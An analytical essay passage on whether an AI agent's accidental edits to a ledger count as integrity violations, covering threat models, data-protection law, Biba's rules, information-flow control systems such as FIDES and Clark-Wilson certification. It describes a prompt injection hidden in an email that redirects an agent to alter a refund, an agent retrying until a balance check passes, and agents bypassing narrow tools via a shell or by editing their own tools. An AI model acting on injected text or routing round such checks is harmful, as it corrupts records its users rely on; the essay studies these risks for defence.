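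A narrower rule avoids this by counting a mistake as an integrity violation only if it changes existing data that the task gave no reason to change. Under this rule, Edits A, B and C are violations, but a wrong answer in a chat is not, and neither is Edit D, which is a requested job done badly. The drawback is that Edit D may stay in the accounts longer than the others and do just as much harm. But the rule fits Shirey's first definition and the reading of "unauthorised" based on the request, and it doesn't treat every bug as a security matter. It also allows the word "attack" to be kept for cases where someone meant to cause harm.

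### What changes when there is no adversary

Whether or not accidental edits are called integrity violations, they differ from attacks in a way that affects which checks are worth having. An attacker studies the checks and goes for the weakest one, while accidents aren't aimed at anything, and people can measure how often they happen.

Suppose an agent damages a share *p* of the files it edits, and a check catches a share *c* of the damaged ones. The share of files with undetected damage is

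*p*(1 − *c*)

If the agent damages one file in ten and the check catches nine in ten of those, one file in a hundred ends up wrong without anyone noticing. That is good enough for many purposes. The calculation is useless against an adversary, because someone who knows the check will make only changes it misses. The defender then has to find out whether any harmful change can get through.

Shirey's glossary gives the example of a parity bit, which records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. It detects a change to any odd number of bits and misses a change to any even number. It is useful against occasional electrical noise, but a forger can evade it by changing two bits. The cyclic redundancy check is a more capable checksum that engineers use where they expect accidental changes. Someone can still deliberately alter the data without changing the check value, because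 the check isn't a cryptographic hash.

In the club's ledger, the rule that each transaction must add up to zero works like a parity bit. It catches Edit A but misses Edit B, which still adds up to zero. The rule is worth having because a careless copyist will make both kinds of error, but it won't catch an embezzler who understands double entry and makes only edits that balance.

A language model looks like an error process because it isn't trying to deceive the treasurer in any of the four edits. But it differs from electrical noise in ways that make the formula less reliable. The error rate depends on the model, the length of the file and the kind of task, so a rate measured on one job may not hold for the next. The errors also tend to look plausible. And two copies of a model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Baek and colleagues warn that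 correlated failures among agents can create a false appearance of consensus.

Retries create another problem because they can turn an error the balance check detects into one it can't. Suppose the harness runs the check after each edit and sends any error message back to the model. The agent makes Edit A, and the check reports that T4 is out by 90. The agent should restore the travel leg to 210, but changing the cash leg to 120 also makes the check pass, and the result is Edit B. Nobody intended this, but an agent that retries until a check passes is searching for changes that pass it, much as an adversary would.

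When an agent isn't malicious, it is worth measuring how often it makes mistakes and running low-effort checks for them. But we can't assume that its mistakes will be randomly distributed between the changes a check can detect and those it can't.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

Two proposals from 2026 redraw the concept for agents, and they treat accidents very differently.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves meaning, so that the machine does what the code prescribes. Likewise, they argue, an agent's actions should faithfully reflect what the user intended. They break this into four conditions:

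- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what its description declares, with no hidden side effects.
- **Instruction integrity:** each action traces back to an instruction from the real user, and not to text that someone planted in a document.
- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where the rules about its origin allow, so that a password from a settings file can't end up in an email.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant material in the data doesn't sway the agent's decisions.

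They state the last condition as a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. Let δ be an addition to the data that doesn't affect the right answer, such as a sentence in a scientific paper praising the paper. Then for every such δ,

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where ⊕ means adding δ to the data. A reviewing agent should give the paper the same score with or without the praise.

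Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. At each step an agent reasons, constructs a tool call, or runs one. An adversary can corrupt the process only by corrupting one of these activities, and at least one condition protects each activity. They compare 11 existing defences against the conditions and find that none fully covers all four.

The argument works only if an adversary causes the trouble, and a mis-execution is indeed defined as a mismatch with the user's intent "due to attacks". All four of the club's edits are compatible with all four conditions. The file tool worked as described, the only instruction came from the treasurer, no secret left the ledger, and nobody planted anything in it. The formula doesn't help either, because it tests whether a decision is stable, not whether it is right, so an agent that gave every paper the same score would satisfy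 it.

A very strict data-flow rule might catch Edits A and B by forbidding any amount from T3 from ending up in T4, but someone would have to write such rules for every field in every file. Qu and colleagues already describe writing policies for each tool as impractical where there are many third-party tools.

The compiler analogy supports counting an agent's mistakes as integrity violations. Compiler correctness is meant to rule out accidental bugs in translation, such as a compiler that turns a 210 into a 120, and has nothing to do with attackers. It is therefore strange that the four conditions exclude mistakes, the case that the analogy fits best.

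Qu and colleagues answer some other objections. They respond to the complaint that judgment integrity is vague by arguing that naming it exposes a gap in existing defences. Others may object that the whole property is too strong for practical systems, and their reply is that it sets a target, as formal verification does for ordinary programs. Both replies would work equally well for a broader property that included accidents. That property would need at least one more condition, that the agent carries out the user's instruction correctly, and nobody knows how to enforce this in general.

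### A threat model with a place for accidents

The method in *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) covers accidents. Analysts use the method, which is adapted from a NIST guide to risk assessment, to work out what could go wrong in a particular agent system and how much it would matter. They list the valuable things in the system, imagine harm to each, and draw a tree of the ways that harm could come about. The possible sources of harm include "accidental" alongside customers, competitors and outsiders, and Van hamme and colleagues recommend always including the accidental source when an agent can run tools on its own.

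In their example, a developer who runs a booking website asks an agent with access to its database to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking must be unpaid, so every booking older than 90 days is marked as cancelled. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system attempts refunds, and the revenue figures are wrong. This is the club's problem on a larger scale, and again the user had asked for a change and the agent had permission to make one.

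For an attack, MATRA estimates likelihood partly by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack needs. An accident has no attacker, so the analyst instead uses an inherent likelihood, such as the chance that the model writes a wrong command. The bookings are damaged only if the model makes the error and the system lets the command run. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as moderately likely and the second as highly likely. They take the lower of the two, combine it with a high impact, and get a risk score of 6 on a scale of 1 to 9. Giving the agent read-only access to the database cuts the score to 3. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, doesn't help, because the agent still has to reach the database to do its work.

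The scores are less reliable than they look, because the likelihoods come from expert judgment rather than measured error rates and the impact rating is questionable. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate and only deliberate damage as high, but the method gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. Using the rating for accidental damage would lower the score from 6 to 4. Read-only access is also a remedy only for agents that don't need to write. The developer had asked for bookings to be cancelled, which a read-only agent can't do.

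The method also keeps a habit from the study of attackers. Where there are several routes to the same step, MATRA takes the likeliest, because an attacker will choose the easiest way in. Accidents don't choose, and their chances accumulate. If an agent has ten independent ways to damage a file, each with a 2% chance per job, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%

and not 2%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths combine, and they suggest looking at the full set of paths as well.

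They describe serious harm without an attacker as a new kind of risk, arguing that integrity damage of this size in traditional systems typically requires an adversary. This is doubtful. The longer essay on Schneier on Security attributes Facebook's global outage in 2021 to a single mistaken command, and database administrators were leaving conditions out of commands long before agents existed. With agents, however, routine requests can now produce such commands without anyone typing or reading them. That is reason enough to give accidents their own branch in the analysis, as MATRA does.

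### What hangs on the answer in law

EU law on personal data explicitly covers accidents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to, among other things, "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, calls an "unauthorised or accidental alteration" of personal data an integrity breach in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A footnote adds that security incidents can arise from internal processing as well as outside attacks.

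Edits A, B and C alter records about named people, so they could qualify as personal data breaches under the GDPR if the club is in the EU. Edit D changes the category of a printing bill and probably involves no personal data. A lawyer could still dispute whether there was a "breach of security" when an authorised agent made an authorised kind of change. But the GDPR also requires appropriate measures to protect personal data from accidental damage, and a club that lets an agent rewrite refund records without any check may not have them.

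An organisation has to record every such breach. It also has to notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A muddled refund of 210 would probably need only an entry in the club's records, but a hospital whose agent had deleted an allergy from a patient's file would probably have to notify the regulator. Failing to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Silent edits are hard to handle under these rules because the 72 hours don't start until someone notices the breach. However, the EDPB expects organisations to have measures in place that detect breaches promptly, so an organisation that hadn't looked for them would have a poor defence.

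US rules instead start with whether an event was authorised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires listed companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents. JD Supra quotes its definition of an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. This includes accidents. Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss* reproduces a passage in which the SEC explained that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence". The SEC's example is customer data that a company exposes by mistake, so it had leaks in mind more than bad edits. But its general statement covers both, and uses the broad reading of "unauthorised" that Schneier's side needs.

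In its law on the security of federal agencies' information, the US Code (2018) defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. An actual or imminent violation of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies also counts as an incident. A more recent release of Title 44 has the same wording.

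Suppose a federal agency's AI agent makes the equivalent of Edit B. The first part of the definition probably doesn't apply, because the agency gave the agent authority to edit the file, although this again depends on whether the authority that matters is over the file or over the specific change. The edit could then be an improper modification, and so a loss of integrity under the same body of law, without being an incident. It would be an incident under the second part, however, if it violated the agency's security policy, for example one that allows an AI agent to change only the records specified in its task.

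## Does Biba's model, which tracks untrusted inputs, catch an agent's own errors?

A policy that forbids edits outside the task is of little use unless something enforces it. Kenneth Biba of the research organisation MITRE studied how to enforce integrity policies on a US Air Force computer that many people would share. His rules appear in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), and developers now apply closely related rules to AI agents.

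### Biba's rules

Military computers already had secrecy levels, but Biba saw that the same levels couldn't protect integrity. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it, so it can't be very secret, but a false entry could disrupt logistics in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. He therefore gave every subject and object a separate integrity level. An object's level reflects how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it, and a subject's level depends mainly on how trustworthy its user is.

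Write i(*x*) for the integrity level of *x*. Biba recommended a policy called strict integrity, which has three rules:

- A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if i(*s*) ≤ i(*o*).
- A subject *s* may write an object *o* only if i(*o*) ≤ i(*s*).
- A subject *s*<sub>1</sub> may invoke another subject *s*<sub>2</sub> (start it or call on it) only if i(*s*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ i(*s*<sub>1</sub>).

The write rule stops an untrusted program from altering trusted data directly. The read rule stops indirect damage, in which a trusted program uses bad data or a sabotaged routine and corrupts trusted data as a result. The invocation rule stops a program from causing damage by calling a more trusted one.

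Together, the read and write rules prevent information from moving up to a higher level. If a subject *s* reads *o*<sub>1</sub> and then writes to *o*<sub>2</sub>, the rules require that

i(*o*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ i(*s*) ≤ i(*o*<sub>1</sub>)

The same holds at every later step, so the last object in a chain never has a higher level than the first.

Biba also described two alternatives, which have the same rules for writing and invoking but let a subject read anything.

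| Policy | Effect of reading a lower-level object | Contamination it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses the read | Direct and indirect |
| Low-water mark | The reader's level falls to the lower of i(*s*) and i(*o*) | Direct and indirect |
| Ring | None | Direct only |

The ring policy relies on each program to check what it reads. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads lower-integrity data can lock itself out of its own files until it is restarted. Biba found this behaviour "rather disagreeable", though the policy looks more flexible than strict integrity. He also described a version that blocks nothing and only records the lowest integrity level of the information that could have affected each object. He thought this might help with auditing but was useless for prevention.

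### Information-flow control for agents

The modern form of this idea is information-flow control. Labels travel with data, and a program checks them before any important action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft for agents. Data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

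When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each item with the label of the conversation so far. If adding an item would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the item in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use the item without reading it, for instance by having a messaging tool send the variable's contents.

If the main model needs information from the item, it can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another untrusted variable. The main model can also open a variable itself, but the rest of the conversation is then untrusted, as under the low-water-mark policy. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, the answer can hardly carry a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the main model read it without making the conversation untrusted.

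Before a consequential action such as a payment, FIDES checks the labels on the tool call and its inputs. For example, a policy might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the message.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks. With the checks on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The checks also blocked useful work, as these completion rates without any attack show (in per cent):

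| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy exists to stop untrusted files from controlling payments.

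In 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental and available only in Python. A developer can have the framework block a file-writing tool once the conversation contains untrusted content, or require a person's approval instead.

Microsoft's documentation recommends ordinary tool-calling rather than FIDES for an agent that takes its data from one trusted place and sends its results to another. The treasurer's rename, which produced Edits A to D, fits that description because the request and the ledger both come from the treasurer and the result goes back into the ledger.

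### What a noninterference theorem guarantees

Noninterference means that untrusted data has no effect on trusted results. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a version of it for agents. They start with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that theorists use to reason about programs. They add labels, a command that sends a prompt to a language model and turns the reply into data or code, and commands to branch or clear a conversation.

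The theorem compares two runs of a program. Let *e*<sub>0</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> be two copies of the program that differ only in their untrusted data, and write *e*<sub>0</sub> ~ *e*<sub>1</sub> to mean that their trusted parts match. Suppose both runs finish, the first with conversation *C*<sub>0</sub> and result *V*<sub>0</sub>, and the second with *C*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>1</sub>. Then

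*C*<sub>0</sub> ~ *C*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>0</sub> ~ *V*<sub>1</sub>

So if an attacker rewrites an outside email in any way at all, every result that the system labels as trusted stays the same. (The full theorem covers any number of levels and confidentiality as well as integrity.)

The proof by Garby and colleagues assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, which real models often don't. Untrusted data may still affect whether the program finishes, and with more than two levels, a program is limited in how it may test labels. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues settled for a weaker guarantee in FIDES because full noninterference would forbid too many tool calls.

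Even without these limitations, the theorem wouldn't help with the club's four edits. It guarantees that trusted results don't depend on untrusted data, and an agent that changes every refund to 120 regardless of what its emails contain satisfies that guarantee.

### Three ways to label the club's agent

Suppose the ledger and the treasurer's request have a high integrity level and outside emails have a low one. Before renaming T3, the agent reads an email from the printer that contains a hidden instruction to change A. Rossi's refund to 120. Under the low-water-mark policy, reading the email lowers the agent's level from high to low, so it can no longer write to the ledger. The attacker's version of Edit B fails, but so does the rename. Under strict integrity, a high-level agent couldn't have opened the email, and under the ring policy the attack could succeed.

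FIDES can do better if the rename doesn't depend on the email, because the agent can leave the email unread in its variable. But the treasurer might have asked the agent to use whatever category the printer suggests, and then untrusted input has to influence the ledger. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of an agent that looks up a cake recipe on a website and buys the ingredients. Their system asks the user to confirm such actions.

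Suppose the agent reads only the treasurer's request and the ledger. Both are high-integrity, so the agent stays high-integrity too, and the rules allow it to make any change to the ledger, including Edits A, B, C and D, none of which involves untrusted data.

Something similar happened when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. A user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, so the agent looked at the amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. This completed the task, but it was a guess, and the policy allowed it because the agent had seen only trusted data.

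Biba knew that his rules would not catch a program's own errors. He separated external threats, where one program interferes with another, from internal ones, where the program itself is malicious "or, more likely, incorrect". In the MITRE report, he left internal threats to program verification, proving in advance that a program behaves correctly. He also wrote that policies based on levels do little to prevent accidental changes. His rules protect a correct program from corruption, but nobody can yet prove that a language model will edit a ledger correctly.

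The club could instead label the agent low from the start, because any model may make mistakes. *APPA* (2026), another design for information-flow control, treats the model as untrusted because of hallucination and faulty reasoning as well as injected instructions. With a low agent, the write rule stops all four faulty edits, but it also stops the correct one, because a low agent can't write to a high ledger. Before any edit goes through, someone or something has to endorse the agent's output, which means checking it and raising it to a higher level.

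### Who endorses the output?

Running the output through another model doesn't count as endorsement. In *SPA* (2026), a quarantined model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, because processing can never raise an integrity label. APPA lets a program assign a label only up to a ceiling declared in advance, so that an unvetted classifier can't mark bad data as trusted.

These rules limit what an endorser may do, but they don't ensure that its endorsements are correct. If the club's endorser only checks that each transaction adds up to zero, it will reject Edit A and raise Edits B, C and D to high integrity. If the treasurer only skims edits before endorsing them, he or she will probably approve Edit C. A wrong edit then has the same label as a correct one, and every agent that later reads the ledger will trust it.

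Biba's rules therefore track where an influence came from, and the endorser must check whether the agent did its work correctly. Clark and Wilson's model is stricter here because it requires a trusted party to certify the method for upgrading data, as Kantarcioglu's *Integrity Policies* points out.

Some mistakes do come from an input, and Biba's rules can catch those. If a committee member wrongly insists that the refund was 120 and the agent makes Edit B in response, the rules would block the edit if the club labels committee members' messages as low. But a club that trusts its committee would label them high, and the edit would go through.

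More detailed labels wouldn't help much with the other mistakes. A system could mark the wrong 120 in T4 as the model's own work, but after a whole-file rewrite, the mark would apply to every number. This is the same weakness source integrity had before, and the club would again have an agent that is low-integrity from the start.

### Does restricting risky actions also limit mistakes?

Microsoft's engineers think information-flow control is useful against mistakes as well as attacks. Their *Information-flow control* gives a rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen through a model's mistake or an attacker's injected prompt, so a check on consequential actions should limit the damage from both.

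Their best example involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. After reading both, the agent drafts a reply to Marco. Only people who could read both emails may read the draft:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the resulting set, so the system won't let the agent send him the draft on its own.

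This does protect against accidents, and any agent that handles confidential data could benefit from it. It works because the mistake is sending data to the wrong place, and the labels record who may receive it. In the club's four edits, the agent writes to the right file but gets the content wrong.

Restricting an agent's actions does give it fewer chances to damage the ledger. Suppose a fifth of the club's jobs involve reading outside email, and the policy blocks the agent from writing to the ledger during those jobs. If they are as error-prone as the others, the ledger receives a fifth fewer bad edits and a fifth fewer good ones, so the chance that any given edit is wrong stays the same.

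A policy can also ignore the labels and send every write to a person. Microsoft's engineers suggest that tools marked as destructive may always warrant a user's review. The treasurer would then see all four faulty edits before they reached the ledger, but the protection would come from the treasurer's reading, not the labels. The engineers also warn that human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant, and they promote information-flow control as a way to ask for approval less often. An approval request can also show where untrusted data came from, which helps with injected instructions, but Edits A to D involve no untrusted data.

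### The cost of labels that only fall

If an agent's integrity level can only fall, the agent becomes less useful as it works, a problem known as label creep. Microsoft's documentation lists this as a limitation of FIDES, where everything after an untrusted item in the conversation is also untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the item. Restarting the program fixed this in Biba's time, but it works only for an agent that keeps no memory. Qu and colleagues want marks on sensitive data to persist between sessions, so a restart wouldn't remove them.

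Good design can reduce the problem. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent reads the untrusted data and returns a sealed, labelled message. The main agent can send this message on without opening it, so the main agent's own label doesn't change. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the variables in FIDES as serving the same purpose.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much a system's design can reduce the loss of usefulness. A system's size and tool allocation strongly affected how labels spread. Some structural features correlated very closely with the loss of usefulness, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 in absolute value. But design alone can't fully prevent the loss, and they conclude that agents also need ways to relax labels.

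One way is to ignore the labels of inputs that made no difference. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first run the model on the full set of documents *C* and get an answer. They then look for a more trusted subset *S* that supports the answer nearly as well. If *U* measures how well the model predicts the answer from a set of documents, the condition is

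*U*(*C*) − *U*(*S*) ≤ λ

where λ is a small tolerance. Finally, they run the model again on *S* alone and return the new answer with the better label. The new answer can't depend on the documents they left out, so the label is safe even if the method misjudged which documents mattered. In a small test on agent conversations, the method gave a more permissive label than a baseline in over 85% of cases. The test used Llama 2 models, which are long out of date.

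Zhong, Chen and colleagues also hide the parts of the history that seem irrelevant, but they choose them with a second model or a trained network, which takes far fewer model calls. On AgentDojo, their system stopped every attack that broke the policy and reduced the number of completed tasks by less than 2%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with soft ones, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input.

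*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. With a small Qwen3 model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, but it sometimes dropped a label it should have kept, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. None of the 34 attack calls in the test got past an integrity policy like the one in FIDES, but that is a small sample, and an attacker who knew how the estimate worked might find a way through.

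Hiding irrelevant material might reduce copying errors in the club's ledger, since Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 did better without unneeded files. But these methods also allow more edits to reach the ledger, and none of them checks whether those edits are correct.

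## Can Clark and Wilson's rules for accounting systems govern an agent?

Biba's rules require someone to endorse an agent's work before it reaches the ledger, but they don't specify how to check it. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, addressed that problem in a 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They drew on bookkeeping, so the club's ledger is close to the kind of data they had in mind. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of a workshop where 38 specialists tested it.

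### Preventing fraud and error

Clark and Wilson argued that military security focused on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. Businesses had developed methods for this long before computers, and Clark and Wilson identified two of them.

One of Clark and Wilson's two methods is the well-formed transaction, which lets people change data only in set ways that keep it sound. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who alters only one of the two entries for a payment leaves the books unbalanced. The other method is separation of duty. In a purchase, one employee requests the goods, another places the order, another records the delivery and another authorises the payment, so nobody working alone can make the company pay for goods that never arrived.

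Well-formed transactions keep the data consistent with itself (internal consistency), while separation of duty keeps it consistent with the world (external consistency). A computer can check that the accounts add up, but not that the goods they list are in the storeroom, so Clark and Wilson relied on several people, each seeing a different part of the purchase, to keep the records accurate.

### The nine rules

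The paper divides data into constrained data items, such as the ledger, and unconstrained data items, such as a number that somebody has just typed. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data, and they take it from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure checks whether constrained data is valid when the procedure runs.

People have to establish that the certification rules (C1 to C5) hold for a particular application, while the computer applies the enforcement rules (E1 to E4) automatically.

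| Rule | What it requires | In the club |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must establish that all constrained data is valid when they run | Add up the ledger and compare closing cash with the bank |
| C2 | A transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data, and a certifier lists which data it may handle | A rename leaves the ledger sound |
| C3 | The assignment of procedures to users must keep duties separate | Whoever approves a refund can't record it |
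| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did | The log shows the rename |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data must transform it validly or reject it, whatever its value | The procedure rejects "twelve" as an amount |
| E1 | Only procedures certified for a constrained data item may change it | Nobody edits the ledger in a text editor |
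| E2 | Users may run only the procedures assigned to them, on the data assigned to them | The treasurer may rename categories in this ledger |
| E3 | The system must verify the identity of anyone who tries to run a procedure | The treasurer logs in |
| E4 | Only the certifier of a procedure may change its list of permissions, and the certifier may not run it | The programmer who approves the rename program doesn't use it on the ledger |

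Together, these rules support an argument by induction that the data stays valid. Write V(*s*) for "state *s* is valid". A verification procedure establishes V(*s*<sub>0</sub>) for the starting state. Rule C2 requires of every transformation procedure *t* that

V(*s*) ⇒ V(*t*(*s*))

If the procedures *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*n*</sub> run one after another, the state stays valid after each step, so V(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>) holds at the end. This result depends on rule E1, which prevents any other change between steps.

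The argument is logically sound, but how much it proves depends on what "valid" means. The workshop's working group on assurance, which studied how to tell whether a system obeys the rules, pointed out that the paper's main example of validity was that the books balance. If that were the only condition, users could corrupt the accounts however they liked as long as the books still balanced. Edit B changes both legs of A. Rossi's refund, so it corrupts the accounts but leaves the books balanced.

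The group also doubted that many useful conditions stay true over a long series of steps. Balance does, because a ledger in which every transaction adds up to zero must also add up to zero. But if the club limits each member to 300 in refunds a year, and the refund procedure checks only that each refund is below 300, a member can get two refunds of 200 and exceed the limit. Checking the member's total for the year would prevent this, but the certifier has to think to require that check.

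### Their criticism of Biba

In Biba's model, typed input has low integrity, and only a trusted program exempt from the ordinary rules can raise it. Clark and Wilson considered this unrealistic, because entering data is the most common thing people do with a business system. Their model makes the upgrade routine by having the certifier approve a method that meets rule C5 for turning typed input into constrained data. They also objected that Biba's model has no equivalent of rule E1, so it can't tie a piece of data to the programs that may change it.

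Biba's rules let an agent that has read only trusted data write anything to the club's ledger, but under Clark and Wilson's rule E1, even a fully trusted user can change the ledger only through a certified procedure. Still, according to the workshop's summary, Clark and Wilson's division into constrained and unconstrained data resembles a two-level Biba policy in which only certified procedures can raise data from the lower level to the higher.

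### The agent as a transformation procedure

Clark and Wilson's rules predate language models, so anyone applying them to an agent has to decide what the agent counts as under those rules. The most obvious choice is a transformation procedure, since the agent takes in a ledger and produces a new one.

An agent in this position fails rule C2. The certifier would have to show that the agent will leave any valid ledger valid, whatever the treasurer asks it to do. Nobody knows how to prove this about a language model, and there are far too many possible ledgers to test. Laban and colleagues also found that even their strongest model damaged documents in most fields, which is evidence against assuming it.

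A defender could reply that certification doesn't require proof. In their comments after the workshop, Clark and Wilson explained that by certification they meant any procedure, acceptable in the context, for making sure a program works correctly. The assurance group also treated assurance as a matter of degree. Perhaps, then, a club could certify an agent that gets 99 jobs in 100 right.

The trouble is that the induction multiplies the errors. If each job leaves a valid ledger valid with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of a hundred jobs do so is

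0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

Ordinary programs have bugs too, but a programmer can usually reproduce a bug, fix it and test the fix. An agent may handle the same request differently next time, and a new version of the model would need to be certified again. A 99% success rate might therefore be good enough for a draft that somebody will review, but it can't support a claim about the state of the ledger at year end.

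### The agent as a user with narrow tools

The agent fits better as a user, like a clerk. Rule E2 then lets it call only the procedures assigned to it, and the certifier has to examine those procedures instead of the model.

Suppose the club's harness gives the agent only one tool with write access, rename_category(transaction, name). The tool is a short ordinary program that finds the transaction, changes the name of its category and saves the ledger. The agent cannot pass it an amount or a payee, so Edits A, B and C become impossible. Edit D remains possible, because the agent can still call rename_category(T3, "Publications"). The agent could also rename the category of the wrong transaction.

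How much protection the club gets depends on how narrow the tool is:

| What the agent can call | Edits A, B and C | Edit D | Renaming T4's category by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that writes the whole file | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| set_field(transaction, field, value) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| rename_category(transaction, name) | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| rename_category(name), with the harness fixing the transaction as T3 | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

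The tool set_field gives the agent as much power over the entries as access to the whole file would. It fails a test from the workshop's group on granularity, which is that a manager should never have to grant one privilege just to confer another. To allow a rename through set_field, the treasurer must also allow changes to amounts. The group recommended that each procedure have a single function, or a few closely related ones, and that a manager be able to predict its effect from its name.

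Developers have begun to design tools for agents in this way. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies a user's project notes by deleting old drafts and merging the rest. The agent can delete a file only if the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder. The model proposes the deletion, and a small audited program checks these conditions and permits or blocks it. An agent that misread a date therefore could not delete last week's draft.

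Narrow tools protect the ledger but not what the agent tells people about it. The assurance group raised this problem with ordinary software. Even if a system protects its stored data carefully, an uncertified program that displays the data can show users wrong figures, and they will act on them. An agent that reports 260 in cash when the ledger correctly shows 170 is such a program.

### A command shell breaks rule E1

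Narrow tools help only if the agent has no other way to change the ledger. Many agents also have a command shell. An agent running under the treasurer's account can use the shell to write and run a short script that replaces any line in the ledger. Rule E1 then no longer holds, so the induction fails.

Running the script also violates separation of duty. The most basic form of that rule in Clark and Wilson's model is that whoever creates a transformation procedure may not run it. A coding agent writes the script and runs it on the ledger within seconds, and nobody certifies it in between. Harnesses filter shell commands by their wording, but this is too unreliable to enforce the rule.

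The operating system can restore it, however. A lecture from UC Davis (2026) explains how to do this on Unix. The ledger belongs to an account that nobody can log into, and each certified procedure has its own locked account with permission to change the ledger. A Unix setting called setuid makes a program run with its owner's permissions instead of those of the user who started it. The club's agent could then change the ledger by running rename_category, but its own scripts could not change it because the agent's account has no write permission.

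The agent could keep its shell under this arrangement, so the main problem is the permissions the shell runs with. The arrangement fails if the agent can act as root, the Unix administrator account, which can take on any other account's identity. The UC Davis lecture describes this problem as unsolvable without changing the nature of root. The arrangement also fails if the agent can edit the program behind rename_category. The granularity group concluded that transformation procedures are themselves constrained data, which would rule out such edits, but a coding agent often has permission to change every file in a project, including its own tools.

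### The agent as a source of unconstrained data

Whatever tools it has, an agent produces text, and under the rules, that text can be treated like input typed by a stranger. Rule C5 then requires a certified procedure that, for every possible text, either turns it into valid data or rejects it.

Even rename_category needs this protection. The club's ledger is a text file, so if the tool inserted names without checking them, an agent could add a whole new transaction by supplying a name that contained line breaks and numbers. To satisfy rule C5, the tool should accept only short names made of letters and spaces, or preferably only names from the club's list of categories. Using the list would also stop Edit D if the club has no category called Publications.

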